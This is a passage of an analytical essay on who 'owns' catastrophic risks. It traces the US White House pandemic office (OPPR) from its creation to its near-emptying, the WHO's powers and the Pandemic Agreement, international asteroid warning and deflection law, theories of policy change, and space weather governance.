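In 2019 the health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans. Federal agencies had already disputed which of them was in charge during that exercise, according to details of the draft report that the *New York Times* published in March 2020. In the real emergency, leadership changed hands twice in about 50 days. The health secretary led the White House task force from late January, Vice President Mike Pence replaced him in late February, and FEMA took over day-to-day operations from the health department on March 19.

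### Many officials and no leader

In *Opportunities to Reduce Potential Duplication in Government Programs* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted more than two dozen presidential appointees with some responsibility for biodefense, which covers both natural epidemics and biological attacks. It found no person or body that had the authority to oversee the whole effort and was accountable for it.

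The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense reached the same conclusion in *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015). The panel was a private group led by former senator Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. Its first recommendation was to put the vice president in charge of biodefense. A White House staff member can ask a cabinet secretary for help, but a vice president who speaks for the president can settle disputes between secretaries and influence their budgets. The panel also wanted one national strategy and one combined budget, so that somebody could see what the government was spending and what it had left out.

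The proposal's obvious weakness was that vice presidents have many other duties and change every four or eight years, so close attention to pandemics might lapse when a new one took office. Obama did not adopt the proposal. When Trump gave Pence the job in 2020, the outbreak had already begun, and it was too late for Pence to supervise the years of preparation that the panel had most wanted a vice president to oversee.

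### A White House team that closed, or merged

Obama chose a smaller change. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, his administration set up a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense on the National Security Council staff and asked Beth Cameron, a civil servant, to lead it. In *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (Washington Post, 2020), she wrote that her team followed outbreaks such as yellow fever in Angola and a deadly bird flu in China, and alerted senior officials when one looked unusual. Cameron thought no single department could handle pandemics, so the White House had to coordinate.

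The White House had created and dropped such posts before. Clinton's staff included a health security adviser from 1998. George W. Bush's administration ended the post, then restored a version of it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Obama administration folded that version into other offices in 2009.

The Trump administration kept the new directorate in 2017, but the White House dissolved it in May 2018, soon after John Bolton became national security adviser. Cameron wrote that this left the country less prepared and contributed to a sluggish response to COVID-19. She acknowledged that biological experts remained at the White House and that nobody could measure the full effect. She also couldn't tell whether Bolton had meant to downgrade the subject or only to shrink the staff.

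Three days later, Tim Morrison (2020), who had led the directorate that took over the work, disputed her account in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office*. He explained that the White House had merged the three teams responsible for arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health. The council's staff had grown to nearly 400, and officials in both parties thought it too large. Morrison believed the combined team was stronger because specialists in related fields could work together, and he listed what it had produced, including a national biodefense strategy and an order to modernize flu vaccines.

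The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. A separate team with its own chief ceased to exist, and a larger team with other duties took on its work. *NSC Pandemic Office Wasn't Shuttered, Just Consolidated*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, argues that organization theory could support either side, but that a team handling both epidemics and weapons might give epidemics lower priority. James Q. Wilson's account of core tasks supports the same concern. The post also argues that good coordination achieves little if the president rejects the advice, which helps neither Cameron's case nor Morrison's.

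Morrison had less support for his claim that the 2018 strategy created real accountability. Trump's memorandum on the strategy put the health secretary in charge of a committee of departments. *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), which the GAO published a month before Morrison's article, found that the departments had not settled who would make their joint decisions or who would enforce them. The health secretary was responsible for the strategy but had no clear power over the other departments.

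### What the 2022 law created

Biden restored the directorate in January 2021. Congress then tried to make the arrangement permanent. In December 2022, as part of a large spending law, it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, written by Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican. The act created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in the Executive Office of the President.

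The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* gives the director a broad remit but limited powers. The director's "primary function" is to advise within the Executive Office and support coordination across the government. The director is the president's principal adviser on pandemics, sits on the National Security Council, and leads a working group of departments. The duties concern natural epidemics and other biological threats, and range from vaccine research to drills and the reviews that follow them.

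One clause calls for the director to provide "strategic direction" to the heads of departments, but the details are milder than that phrase suggests. They mention setting goals, helping to clarify who does what, and supporting ways to measure progress. The working group can only make recommendations. Other agencies are "authorized", but not required, to give the director information. The director can borrow an employee only if the head of the employee's agency agrees. Nothing in the law lets the director order the CDC to change a test, move money from one department to another, or release supplies.

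There was a reasonable case for these limits. Other laws make the health secretary responsible for declaring public health emergencies, and departments answer to Congress for the money they spend. An adviser who could overrule them might confuse the chain of command during an outbreak, when confusion does the most harm. But the limits also mean that all the director's influence comes from the president, so departments can safely ignore a director the president doesn't listen to.

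The law provides for some outside checking. The director had to publish a five-year outlook within the office's first year. House and Senate committees were to receive a report by the end of June 2024 and another every two years after that. But the Senate does not confirm the director, so legislators have one fewer occasion to question the director in public.

### Borrowed people and no budget

The Biden administration opened the office on July 21, 2023. According to the American Hospital Association's notice *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023), the office took over the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, and Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and physician, became its first director on August 7.

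Congress had authorized the office without giving it a budget, much as it had ordered NASA's asteroid survey in 2005 without funding it. Friedrichs described the effects to CNN's Goodman in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*. His staff estimated that performing all the office's assigned functions would cost about $6.8 million a year. Biden asked for $6.2 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress was funding the government through stopgap bills and never appropriated it. Congress did add some money to the Executive Office's overall budget, but didn't reserve it for OPPR. The office cost about $2 million to run in 2024, TIME reported, and other agencies kept paying many of its staff.

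Friedrichs's staff spent much of their time on bird flu, which appeared in American dairy cattle in March 2024. At first they met daily with the CDC, the Department of Agriculture and other agencies, and by the end of Biden's term they met weekly. They helped arrange a milk-testing program and a vaccine contract with the drug company Moderna, and wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks. Most of the praise for this work comes from people who did it or worked alongside them. By January 2025 at least 66 Americans had caught the virus, but it had not begun to spread between people. The office can't be credited with preventing that spread, because the virus had not yet shown the ability to spread that way.

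Sources agree that the office's staff later shrank, but they differ on how large it had been. *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, published by the news site NOTUS, gives a peak of 15 in 2024, while a former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, recalls more than 20. Some sources may have left out people on loan.

| Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
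| Peak, 2024 | 15 | NOTUS |
| Peak, undated | About 20, or more than 20 | Goodman; Think Global Health |
| Mid-January 2025 | 18 | TIME |
| January 20, 2025, after the handover | 6 | Think Global Health |
| March 2025 | 1 | Goodman |
| End of June 2025 | 0 | Think Global Health |
| July 2026 | 1 | NOTUS |

Of the office's 18 people in January 2025, 14 were career officials on temporary assignment. They could return to their own agencies when their assignments ended, so the new administration did not have to dismiss anyone.

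### The director who was never appointed

In February 2025, CBS News reported that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker, a veterinarian who had commanded the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, to head the office. Ashish Jha, who had coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, called Parker a very good choice. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (2025) reported that other specialists were relieved.

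Parker never got the job of leading the office. He had instead become senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response on the National Security Council staff, and the White House had not corrected the reports that he had been appointed. Those reports did some of the harm that a nominal owner can do, because for nearly six months many people who might have complained about an empty post believed that a respected expert held it. In July 2026, NOTUS still described him as the office's appointed leader.

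Parker resigned in July 2025. He had spent months trying to hire people, but his team had only one part-time employee when he left, according to passages from STAT's report in hogvet51's blog post *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*. OPPR had no leader or staff. The White House denied that it had lost expertise and said that the Homeland Security Council, which shares a staff with the National Security Council, had taken over the subject.

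### How to empty an office that the law requires

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, told Goodman that a president can't dismantle an agency that Congress has set up. Trump did not try to, but the 2022 law left him enough discretion to get nearly the same result by doing nothing.

The law provides for a director appointed by the president but sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. It lets the director hire "not more than 25" employees but sets no minimum, and without a director, nobody can use that hiring power. Borrowed staff leave when their assignments end. Because Congress gave the office no budget line of its own, no unspent money accumulates that an auditor might notice.

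A separate appropriation would have made this harder but not impossible. A 1974 law restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has provided for a particular purpose, but Trump's administration has disputed those restrictions in other cases, and funding the office would not have ensured that anyone was appointed to direct it.

Congress's other means of enforcement were weak too. A private citizen who sued would have to show that the vacancy injured them personally, which is difficult when it somewhat raises the risk for everybody. The law's second report to Congress was due at the end of June 2026, when the office had been empty for a year, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Murray objected publicly, but her party was in the minority and could not call hearings or write the spending bills.

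Moving the work into the National Security Council also made it harder to inspect. People outside government could request OPPR's records, but the law on presidential records shields the council's from disclosure, as Goodman explained. In July 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) asked OPPR and the health department for the plans that now guide the response to an outbreak. The group could not tell whether the administration had replaced the earlier playbook. Former officials told NOTUS that the playbook had gone to the council when the office closed, and one thought the administration had taken it out again.

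ASPR's experience suggests that Senate confirmation is not a better safeguard. Its head needs the Senate's approval, and in November 2026 the list of health officials kept by KFF, a research organization, showed a principal deputy at ASPR but no assistant secretary. ASPR still had programs and money that an official had to manage in the meantime, while an advisory office has much less to keep it going.

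### The administration's reasons

During his campaign, Trump told TIME in April 2024 that the office was "a way of giving out pork" and an expensive answer to a problem that nobody can solve in advance. He argued that a government has to move quickly when it sees a pandemic starting, and that the country had learned how to mobilize. In 2018 he had similarly defended cuts to public health staff by saying that he disliked having thousands of people around when he didn't need them, according to Government Executive's *Trump Defended Cuts to Public-Health Agencies, on Video* (2020).

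Trump's complaint about cost makes more sense if he meant the spending that such an office encourages, since the office itself cost $2 million a year, which is tiny by federal standards. Friedrichs credited his team with a $2.8 billion effort that included payments to dairy farmers and milk testing, and a skeptic could fairly ask how much of that prevented disease.

His argument for waiting resembles Aaron Wildavsky's case for resilience, and it is sensible for tasks a government can start quickly. But developing a vaccine or finding a supplier of masks takes months, and an epidemic can double many times in that period. Suppose cases double every five days and preparation saves 30 days. Cases would grow 64-fold in those 30 days. This growth rate is hypothetical, though early outbreaks of COVID-19 sometimes grew faster. An office is worth its cost only if it saves those days, and a staff of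 20 with no power to give orders may not save them.

The White House's other reason is that someone else was doing the job. In July 2026 a spokesperson told NOTUS that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together with the agencies. This is a legitimate way to organize the work, and it has defenders outside the administration. Raj Panjabi, who ran the National Security Council's biodefense team under Biden, told Goodman in March 2025 that the council's procedures make it easier to get decisions, and that he thought it good to have one person, Parker, in charge. Parker left four months later. The White House had again divided ownership, this time among three councils with almost nobody on the staff.

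### Sara Brenner and the position in December 2026

In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and other outbreaks in the United States, the White House put Sara Brenner in charge of OPPR. Brenner, a physician and former deputy head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was on loan from the health department. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, returned to the National Security Council as director of bioresponse. *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (Benen, 2026) puts OPPR's staff at two, probably because it includes Idowu.

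Former officials who spoke to NOTUS thought both women were capable but the team was far too small. One said that agencies sometimes need somebody to break a tie and say who is in charge. Brenner may have been able to do that because she was close to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The office's influence depends on access, so a trusted director with no staff could accomplish more than an outsider with a staff of twenty. But without staff, she could not also have written plans, run exercises and followed several outbreaks.

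KFF still listed her as OPPR's director on November 10. On November 30 the administration made her acting head of the FDA. The Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), left open what would happen to her White House post. If she has kept it, the pandemic office has a part-time director who also runs the FDA; otherwise, the office may be empty again.

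OPPR never fully met the five conditions for ownership. At its best, under Friedrichs, it had a legal duty to coordinate and a named official, and it had to report to Congress. But its staff was borrowed, it had no dependable funding, and it could only persuade, not command. As of December 2026, the duty is still law, but it is uncertain whether any official is working to fulfill it. ASPR and the CDC still have staff and funding for their parts of the work.

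### Did preparation make a difference?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the *Global Health Security Index* in October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. It scored the readiness of 195 countries out of 100, based on matters such as laboratories, emergency plans and hospitals. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, although its separate White House directorate had been gone for 17 months and more than a million Americans would later die of COVID-19.

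The index is at best an indirect test of ownership, because it mostly measures what a country has, and a country can have excellent laboratories without anyone who can make them work together. But if even laboratories and plans made no difference, it would be hard to believe that an office to coordinate them did.

Early studies were discouraging. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey and colleagues (2020) found little agreement between rich countries' rankings and how they had coped in the first months. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had reported more cases and deaths.

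That result probably says more about the data than about preparedness. COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people, and high-scoring countries tend to have old populations and good records. Suppose that in two countries the disease kills 10 of every 1,000 people over 65 and 0.2 of every 1,000 younger people. In the first country 20 percent of people are over 65, and in the second 5 percent. The deaths per 1,000 people are

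(0.20 × 10) + (0.80 × 0.2) = 2.16

(0.05 × 10) + (0.95 × 0.2) = 0.69

The first country seems to have done three times worse, though a person of any given age was equally safe in both. If the second country also records only one death in three, its official rate falls to 0.23, and the first appears more than nine times worse. Markovic and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle* that age, unrecorded deaths and the virus's earlier arrival in rich countries explained most of the odd pattern.

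*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma et al., 2023) corrected for both age and under-reporting. It used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that would normally occur, and compared each country's total with what its age structure would predict. On this measure, countries with higher scores on the index lost fewer people. One of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped lead the work on the index and so had a stake in the answer, but a critic would also want these corrections.

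*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), a study in *The Lancet* covering 177 countries up to September 2021, reached a different conclusion. Even with adjustments, it found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infections that were fatal. Age alone explained about 47 percent of the variation in that share. Countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. The researchers estimated that the world might have had 40 percent fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, but noted that this holds only if trust was the cause.

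The two studies measured different outcomes, which may account for part of the conflict. Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full, and good preparation could prevent some of those deaths without preventing many infections. Richer countries also tend to score higher, and no comparison of countries can fully separate the effect of a rich country's plans from the effect of its other advantages. The evidence supports at most a modest benefit from preparedness, and it gives no reason to expect that a high score will protect a country whose people ignore official advice.

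COVID-19 death rates also varied widely between U.S. states, although all had the same federal government. After adjusting for age and existing illness, Bollyky and colleagues (2023, *The Lancet*) found rates ranging from 147 per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona. States that spent more on public health did not have lower death rates. A better federal owner could have lowered the rate in every state, and a comparison between states would not detect that. But much of the outcome would still have depended on governors and residents.

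The delay in issuing new laboratory safety rules illustrates what can happen without a coordinator. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and gave his science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. The office had still not issued them in July 2026. Under Biden, OPPR had helped finish such policies. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible at the White House kept leaving. Scientists and officials also disagree about which experiments the rules should cover, which could have caused some of the delay whoever was in charge.

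## International bodies: responsibility without power to act

A disease can cross a border in a day, and an asteroid that an American telescope discovers may be heading for Africa. Countries without their own telescopes or vaccine factories depend on what others choose to do, unless an international body has a duty to protect them. The World Health Organization (WHO) comes closest to being such a body for pandemics. The United Nations has endorsed two groups that share information and advice about asteroids.

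### Two groups that can warn and advise

By 2010, an association of astronauts had recommended three international groups for dealing with a threatening asteroid: one to issue warnings, one to plan deflection missions, and one to authorize those missions on behalf of governments. Governments never created the third, but in December 2013 the UN General Assembly endorsed versions of the first two, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). Both started in 2014, according to IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017).

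NASA coordinates IAWN, a worldwide collaboration of astronomers and modelers. According to IAWN, its participants look for dangerous objects, measure them and pool their observations. In SMPAG, space agencies study how a mission might deflect an asteroid. In February 2025 it had 19 members and seven observers, including India's and Spain's agencies, which had just joined, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*.

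IAWN issues warnings at NASA's threshold, a 1 percent chance of impact by an object wider than 10 meters. UN-SPIDER, a UN program on space and disasters, advises countries to plan preparations on the ground at a 10 percent chance of impact within 20 years. SMPAG becomes active at 1 percent, but only for objects wider than 50 meters. Starting on space missions at lower odds than ground preparations makes sense because spacecraft take years to build.

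When the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed the warning threshold in January 2025, IAWN notified the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which notified every member state. It was the first asteroid to meet the threshold since the General Assembly acknowledged the two groups in 2015, according to the Global Challenges Foundation.

### Who can authorize a deflection?

Neither IAWN nor SMPAG can order a deflection. IAWN provides information, and the agencies in SMPAG take instructions from their own governments. In *Legal Issues in Planetary Defense*, slides for an early SMPAG discussion, Drube and Harris asked at what level of the UN national representatives could authorize a mission. SMPAG set up a legal working group in 2016, and SMPAG (2021) summarizes the group's conclusions. The group's experts called several of these conclusions tentative and did not speak for their governments.

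They found that a state must try to protect its own people, as far as its resources allow, but has no duty to help other states "in any particular way or to any particular degree." States do have some duty to share what they know, so a country without rockets can expect other states to warn it about an asteroid but can't require them to deflect it.

The law also restricts the use of nuclear explosives against asteroids, the method that NASA judged most powerful in 2007. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from stationing nuclear weapons in space, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions there for any purpose. Most of the leading space powers have joined both treaties. A government that used a nuclear explosive anyway could argue that it had no other reasonable way to save lives, or that other governments had consented, but governments that objected or stayed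 silent could still complain.

Only the UN Security Council can set such prohibitions aside. If it finds a threat to the peace, it can authorize or even require states to break their other treaty obligations, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. The General Assembly can recommend a mission but cannot make it lawful, and the UN's space committee can offer only political support.

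### What the WHO can do in an epidemic

The WHO has a stronger legal basis. Governments rewrote its International Health Regulations in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and the rules now cover 196 countries, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Governments must report outbreaks that might spread abroad. The WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern, defined as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

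The director-general then recommends measures, such as screening travelers, but governments don't have to follow them. A country that hides an outbreak breaks the rules, yet the WHO can't fine it and needs its permission to send in inspectors.

In 2024, WHO members amended the Regulations. The amended text, published by the Council of the EU, adds a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency. The disease must be spreading widely across countries, overwhelming their health systems and seriously disrupting society or the economy, or be at high risk of doing these things. It must also require rapid international action. The director-general can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed.

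Under the amendments, each government must also designate a National IHR Authority to coordinate how its country carries out the Regulations, although international law can't ensure that the authority has enough money or staff.

Amendments to the Regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline, according to the South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on July 18, 2025, as ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025) reports. A few other countries also rejected them, and the amendments took effect for most of the rest on September 19.

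### A treaty that no country can sign yet

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on May 20, 2025, binds only countries that ratify it. Under its most concrete provision, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share the resulting products in return.

In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 percent of its vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO as it produced them, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025). It would donate at least half of that. A company producing 10 million vaccine doses a week would set aside 2 million, donating at least 1 million and offering the rest at an affordable price.

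Negotiators left the details of the exchange to an annex. Under the resolution adopting the agreement (WHO, 2025), countries cannot sign until the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, has adopted the annex too, so as of early December 2026 no country has ratified the agreement. It will enter into force after 60 ratifications, according to an announcement from the WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2025). Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, expected that reaching 60 could take years.

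The annex was due in May 2026, but the Assembly gave negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, but they differ on who should hold the samples and data and when a company should start to owe something in return. Under the African plan, samples and data would stay with the countries or regions that supplied them, and companies would have to sign a contract with the WHO before getting access.

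The African governments worry that they will hand over samples at once and receive vaccines only when it suits the manufacturers. Others point out that companies may get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that countries will share quickly only if they can trace how companies use the material and see what they get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

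In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential," according to an advocacy group's account, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). On November 13, after another round of talks, members again committed to finishing the PABS annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

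Even after it enters into force, the agreement would not let the WHO change national laws or order countries to take specific actions, according to IISD, a research institute. It only "urged" countries to have a body that coordinates their government departments. If a pandemic emergency occurs before then, the 2025 resolution asks countries to follow the agreement voluntarily.

### The United States leaves the WHO

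President Trump ordered the US withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the WHO lost its largest donor and that other countries reduced their contributions. Its base budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, down from a planned $5.3 billion. Of the 9,401 people it employed at the start of 2025, 2,371 left within half a year.

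Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, accused the WHO of ignoring a warning from Taiwan in late 2019 about an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. If the WHO was too slow, giving it more power to investigate would have been one remedy, but the United States had already rejected much milder changes. A government can reasonably decide that an organization isn't worth reforming, though in this case the United States gave up its vote on any reform.

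Other members have replaced only some of the money. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their membership fees by 20 percent, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). China promised an extra $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, but 17 months later no payment had been recorded. The budget had fallen by $1.1 billion over two years, or $550 million a year, so even China's full contribution would cover less than a fifth of the cut.

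The United States has also opposed international commitments that required little of it. In October 2026, Raw Story's *‘They are going to kill us’* (2026) reported that the United States was one of three countries to vote against a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness. The declaration welcomed the Pandemic Agreement and called on negotiators to finish the annex.

### The five conditions above the state

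| Body | Legal duty | Answerable official | Money and staff | Power to act | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN | None | A coordinator at NASA | Its members' own | Can warn | Yearly briefing to a UN subcommittee |
| SMPAG | None | A chair from a member agency | Its members' own, plus a UN secretariat | Can advise | Yearly briefing to a UN subcommittee |
| WHO | To coordinate and warn | Director-general | Its own, but governments can withdraw support | Can declare emergencies and recommend measures | Member governments |
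| UN Security Council | To keep the peace | None | None for these risks | Can authorize or require action | None |

The WHO meets more of the conditions than the White House pandemic office ever did, since it has thousands of staff and a publicly known official in charge. It mainly lacks power. Outside oversight is also awkward, because the governments that supervise the WHO are the ones whose outbreaks it may have to expose. The Pandemic Agreement would add a conference of the countries that join it, but the conference could adopt only non-binding measures on prevention and surveillance.

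The bodies that know about asteroid threats lack the power to act on them. The UN Security Council could order a deflection, but it has no duty to prepare for one.

### Is coordination among national owners enough?

There is a good case for leaving ownership with national governments. Only one country has to succeed in deflecting an asteroid, so the world needs one able country more than it needs a world agency. International law also makes it fairly safe for a country to issue a warning. SMPAG's legal experts concluded that a state that issues a careful estimate in good faith owes nothing if the asteroid misses, even if other countries spent money preparing.

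In a pandemic, national governments run the hospitals, hold the power to quarantine people and, in democracies, answer to voters. If the WHO could give governments orders, it might also learn less about outbreaks, because governments would have more reason to hide them. Many governments would probably have refused a Pandemic Agreement that gave the WHO that power.

International coordination works only while countries with the necessary capabilities take part. NASA coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and pays for the leading asteroid surveys, but no international rule requires it to continue. The European Space Agency has its own center for tracking near-Earth objects, so warnings would continue if NASA withdrew, but astronomers would find fewer asteroids.

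The United States, the country most able to respond to pandemics, has already left the WHO. It can still protect its own population in many ways, but controlling a disease depends on the countries least able to contain it, and the WHO now has fewer people to help poor countries find outbreaks early. The annex might allow American drug companies to sign contracts with the WHO even if their government stays out, which would limit the damage.

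Coordination is least adequate when countries' interests conflict, as they could during a deflection. Suppose an asteroid is heading straight for the center of the Earth. If we ignore the Earth's gravity, a mission has to shift the asteroid's path by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometers, to make it miss. If the push is only a third as strong as planned, the asteroid still hits, but roughly 2,000 kilometers from the original impact point and perhaps in a different country.

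Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage the spacecraft causes on the ground, even if the state took every reasonable precaution. If an attempt to deflect an asteroid went wrong, the asteroid would do the damage, but the legal experts thought the launching state would ordinarily still be liable. A state that did nothing would not be liable, because it had no duty to help. The law therefore gives a country that could deflect an asteroid, but is not itself in danger, a reason not to try.

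The legal excuses are also weakest here. A state can plead necessity only if its action does not seriously harm another state's essential interests, which rules out moving an impact onto a neighbor's city. It can plead distress to save lives, but not if it endangers more people than it might save, so the plea could cover moving an impact from a city to a desert. Someone would have to compare those risks beforehand, and no international body has that job. Camacho-Lara, who helped set up both asteroid groups, thinks a clearly defined process for such decisions may never exist.

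The legal experts suggested that governments discuss liability before any mission. Agreement should be easier while nobody knows where the next asteroid will fall, but the few countries able to deflect one already know they would be the ones paying.

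## What produced the designated owners

In practice, national governments decide whether a catastrophic risk gets an owner. The United States took decades to designate one for either asteroid impacts or pandemics. Political scientists have two well-known theories of why governments act when they do.

### Windows and disasters

John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that three processes run more or less independently. People come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of an accident or an alarming statistic. Specialists develop proposals, often years before any politician wants one. Politics shifts as elections and appointments bring in people with different priorities. Major change becomes likely when all three come together at the same time, which Kingdon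 called a policy window. Somebody still has to push a proposal through before the window closes.

The 1994 comet collision with Jupiter created an opportunity for action on asteroids, but interest had faded by the time NASA sent Congress a search plan. The 2010 design for a planetary defense office fared better because it was still available when the 2014 audit created another opportunity.

Kingdon's theory is hard to disprove, because anyone looking back at a successful law can find a problem, a proposal and a supportive politician. It does imply that ready-made proposals should do well, but the pandemic case is ambiguous evidence for this. The Blue Ribbon panel wanted the vice president to run biodefense. After COVID-19, Congress instead created an advisory office more like Obama's old directorate, which was also a ready-made model.

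Thomas Birkland put more weight on disasters. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He found that similar events can have different effects on policy. An organized community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better preparation. There was no comparable community for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

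By that standard, asteroids resemble earthquakes. Astronomers had a plan ready when the false alarm of March 1998 made front-page news, and NASA promised a search goal two months later. But very rare catastrophes produce few focusing events, and those are usually far smaller than the catastrophe itself.

### The causes compared

| Candidate cause | Asteroids | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster or near miss | The 1998 false alarm came just before NASA's search goal, and Chelyabinsk before a doubling of the budget | Katrina came before the law that created ASPR, Ebola before the White House directorate, and COVID-19 before OPPR |
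| Persistent legislators | Brown, then Rohrabacher, from 1990 to 2005 | Burr sponsored the 2006 law and, with Murray, the 2022 one |
| Expert reports | The 1992 study supplied a search plan, and the 2010 task force designed the office | Auditors and the Blue Ribbon panel described the divided ownership, but Congress did not adopt the panel's remedy |
| Statutory deadlines | The White House letter arrived on the day it was due; NASA missed the 2020 search deadline | Little visible effect |
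| Audits | The 2014 audit gave NASA grounds for creating the office | Critical audits in 2011 and 2020, with no clear link to the 2022 law |
| An agency that already had the skill | NASA | Several agencies had parts of it |
| Low cost and no opposing industry | About $4 million a year at first, and no industry stood to lose | OPPR needed about $7 million a year and could not regulate anyone |

Every large step on pandemics followed an emergency, but the 2005 law and the 2010 letter on asteroids did not follow any damage. A defender of Birkland could point to December 2004, when astronomers briefly put the odds that Apophis would hit the Earth in 2029 at about 1 in 37. That scare may have helped the 2005 law pass, but Rohrabacher's subcommittee had held its hearing on smaller asteroids two years earlier.

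Deadlines seem to work when the task is cheap. Holdren could meet his deadline by writing a letter, but NASA needed hundreds of millions of dollars to meet the 2020 search deadline, and no official faced a penalty for missing it.

The next table shows the number of years from scientific recognition to each step. For asteroids, the count starts with the Alvarez paper of 1980. For pandemics, it starts in 1992, when the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, warned in *Emerging Infections* that new diseases would threaten the United States.

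| Step | Asteroids | Years | Pandemics | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official assignment | 1990, Congress asks NASA for studies | 10 | 1998, Clinton's staff includes a health security adviser | 6 |
| Program with a goal or a head | 1998, NASA's search goal and small office | 18 | 2006, Congress creates ASPR | 14 |
| Duty in law | 2005, survey act | 25 | 2006, the same law | 14 |
| A lead for more of the risk | 2010, White House letter | 30 | 2018, health secretary leads the biodefense strategy | 26 |
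| Dedicated office opens | 2016, PDCO | 36 | 2023, OPPR | 31 |
| Dedicated office in law | 2022 | 42 | 2022 | 30 |

The table shows that asteroid impact and pandemics both got designated owners in small steps, and even COVID-19 produced only one more small step. The table can't show that pandemics got an owner faster, because its pandemic figures count from 1992. Doctors knew about pandemics long before then, and counting from the influenza of 1918 would add 74 years to each figure.

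### Space weather: roles without a catastrophe

Space weather means disturbances that the Sun causes near the Earth. A large solar eruption can disrupt satellites and radio, and it can distort the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines. A very powerful storm struck in 1859, when the telegraph was the main electrical network. A weaker one blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in March 1989. No storm has yet done catastrophic damage to a modern economy.

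The White House nevertheless published a national space weather strategy in October 2015, and a year later President Obama signed an order that divided the work. The Commerce Department would forecast storms for civilians and the Defense Department for the military. The Energy Department would look after the power grid, and Homeland Security would coordinate the emergency response. NASA and the National Science Foundation would do research.

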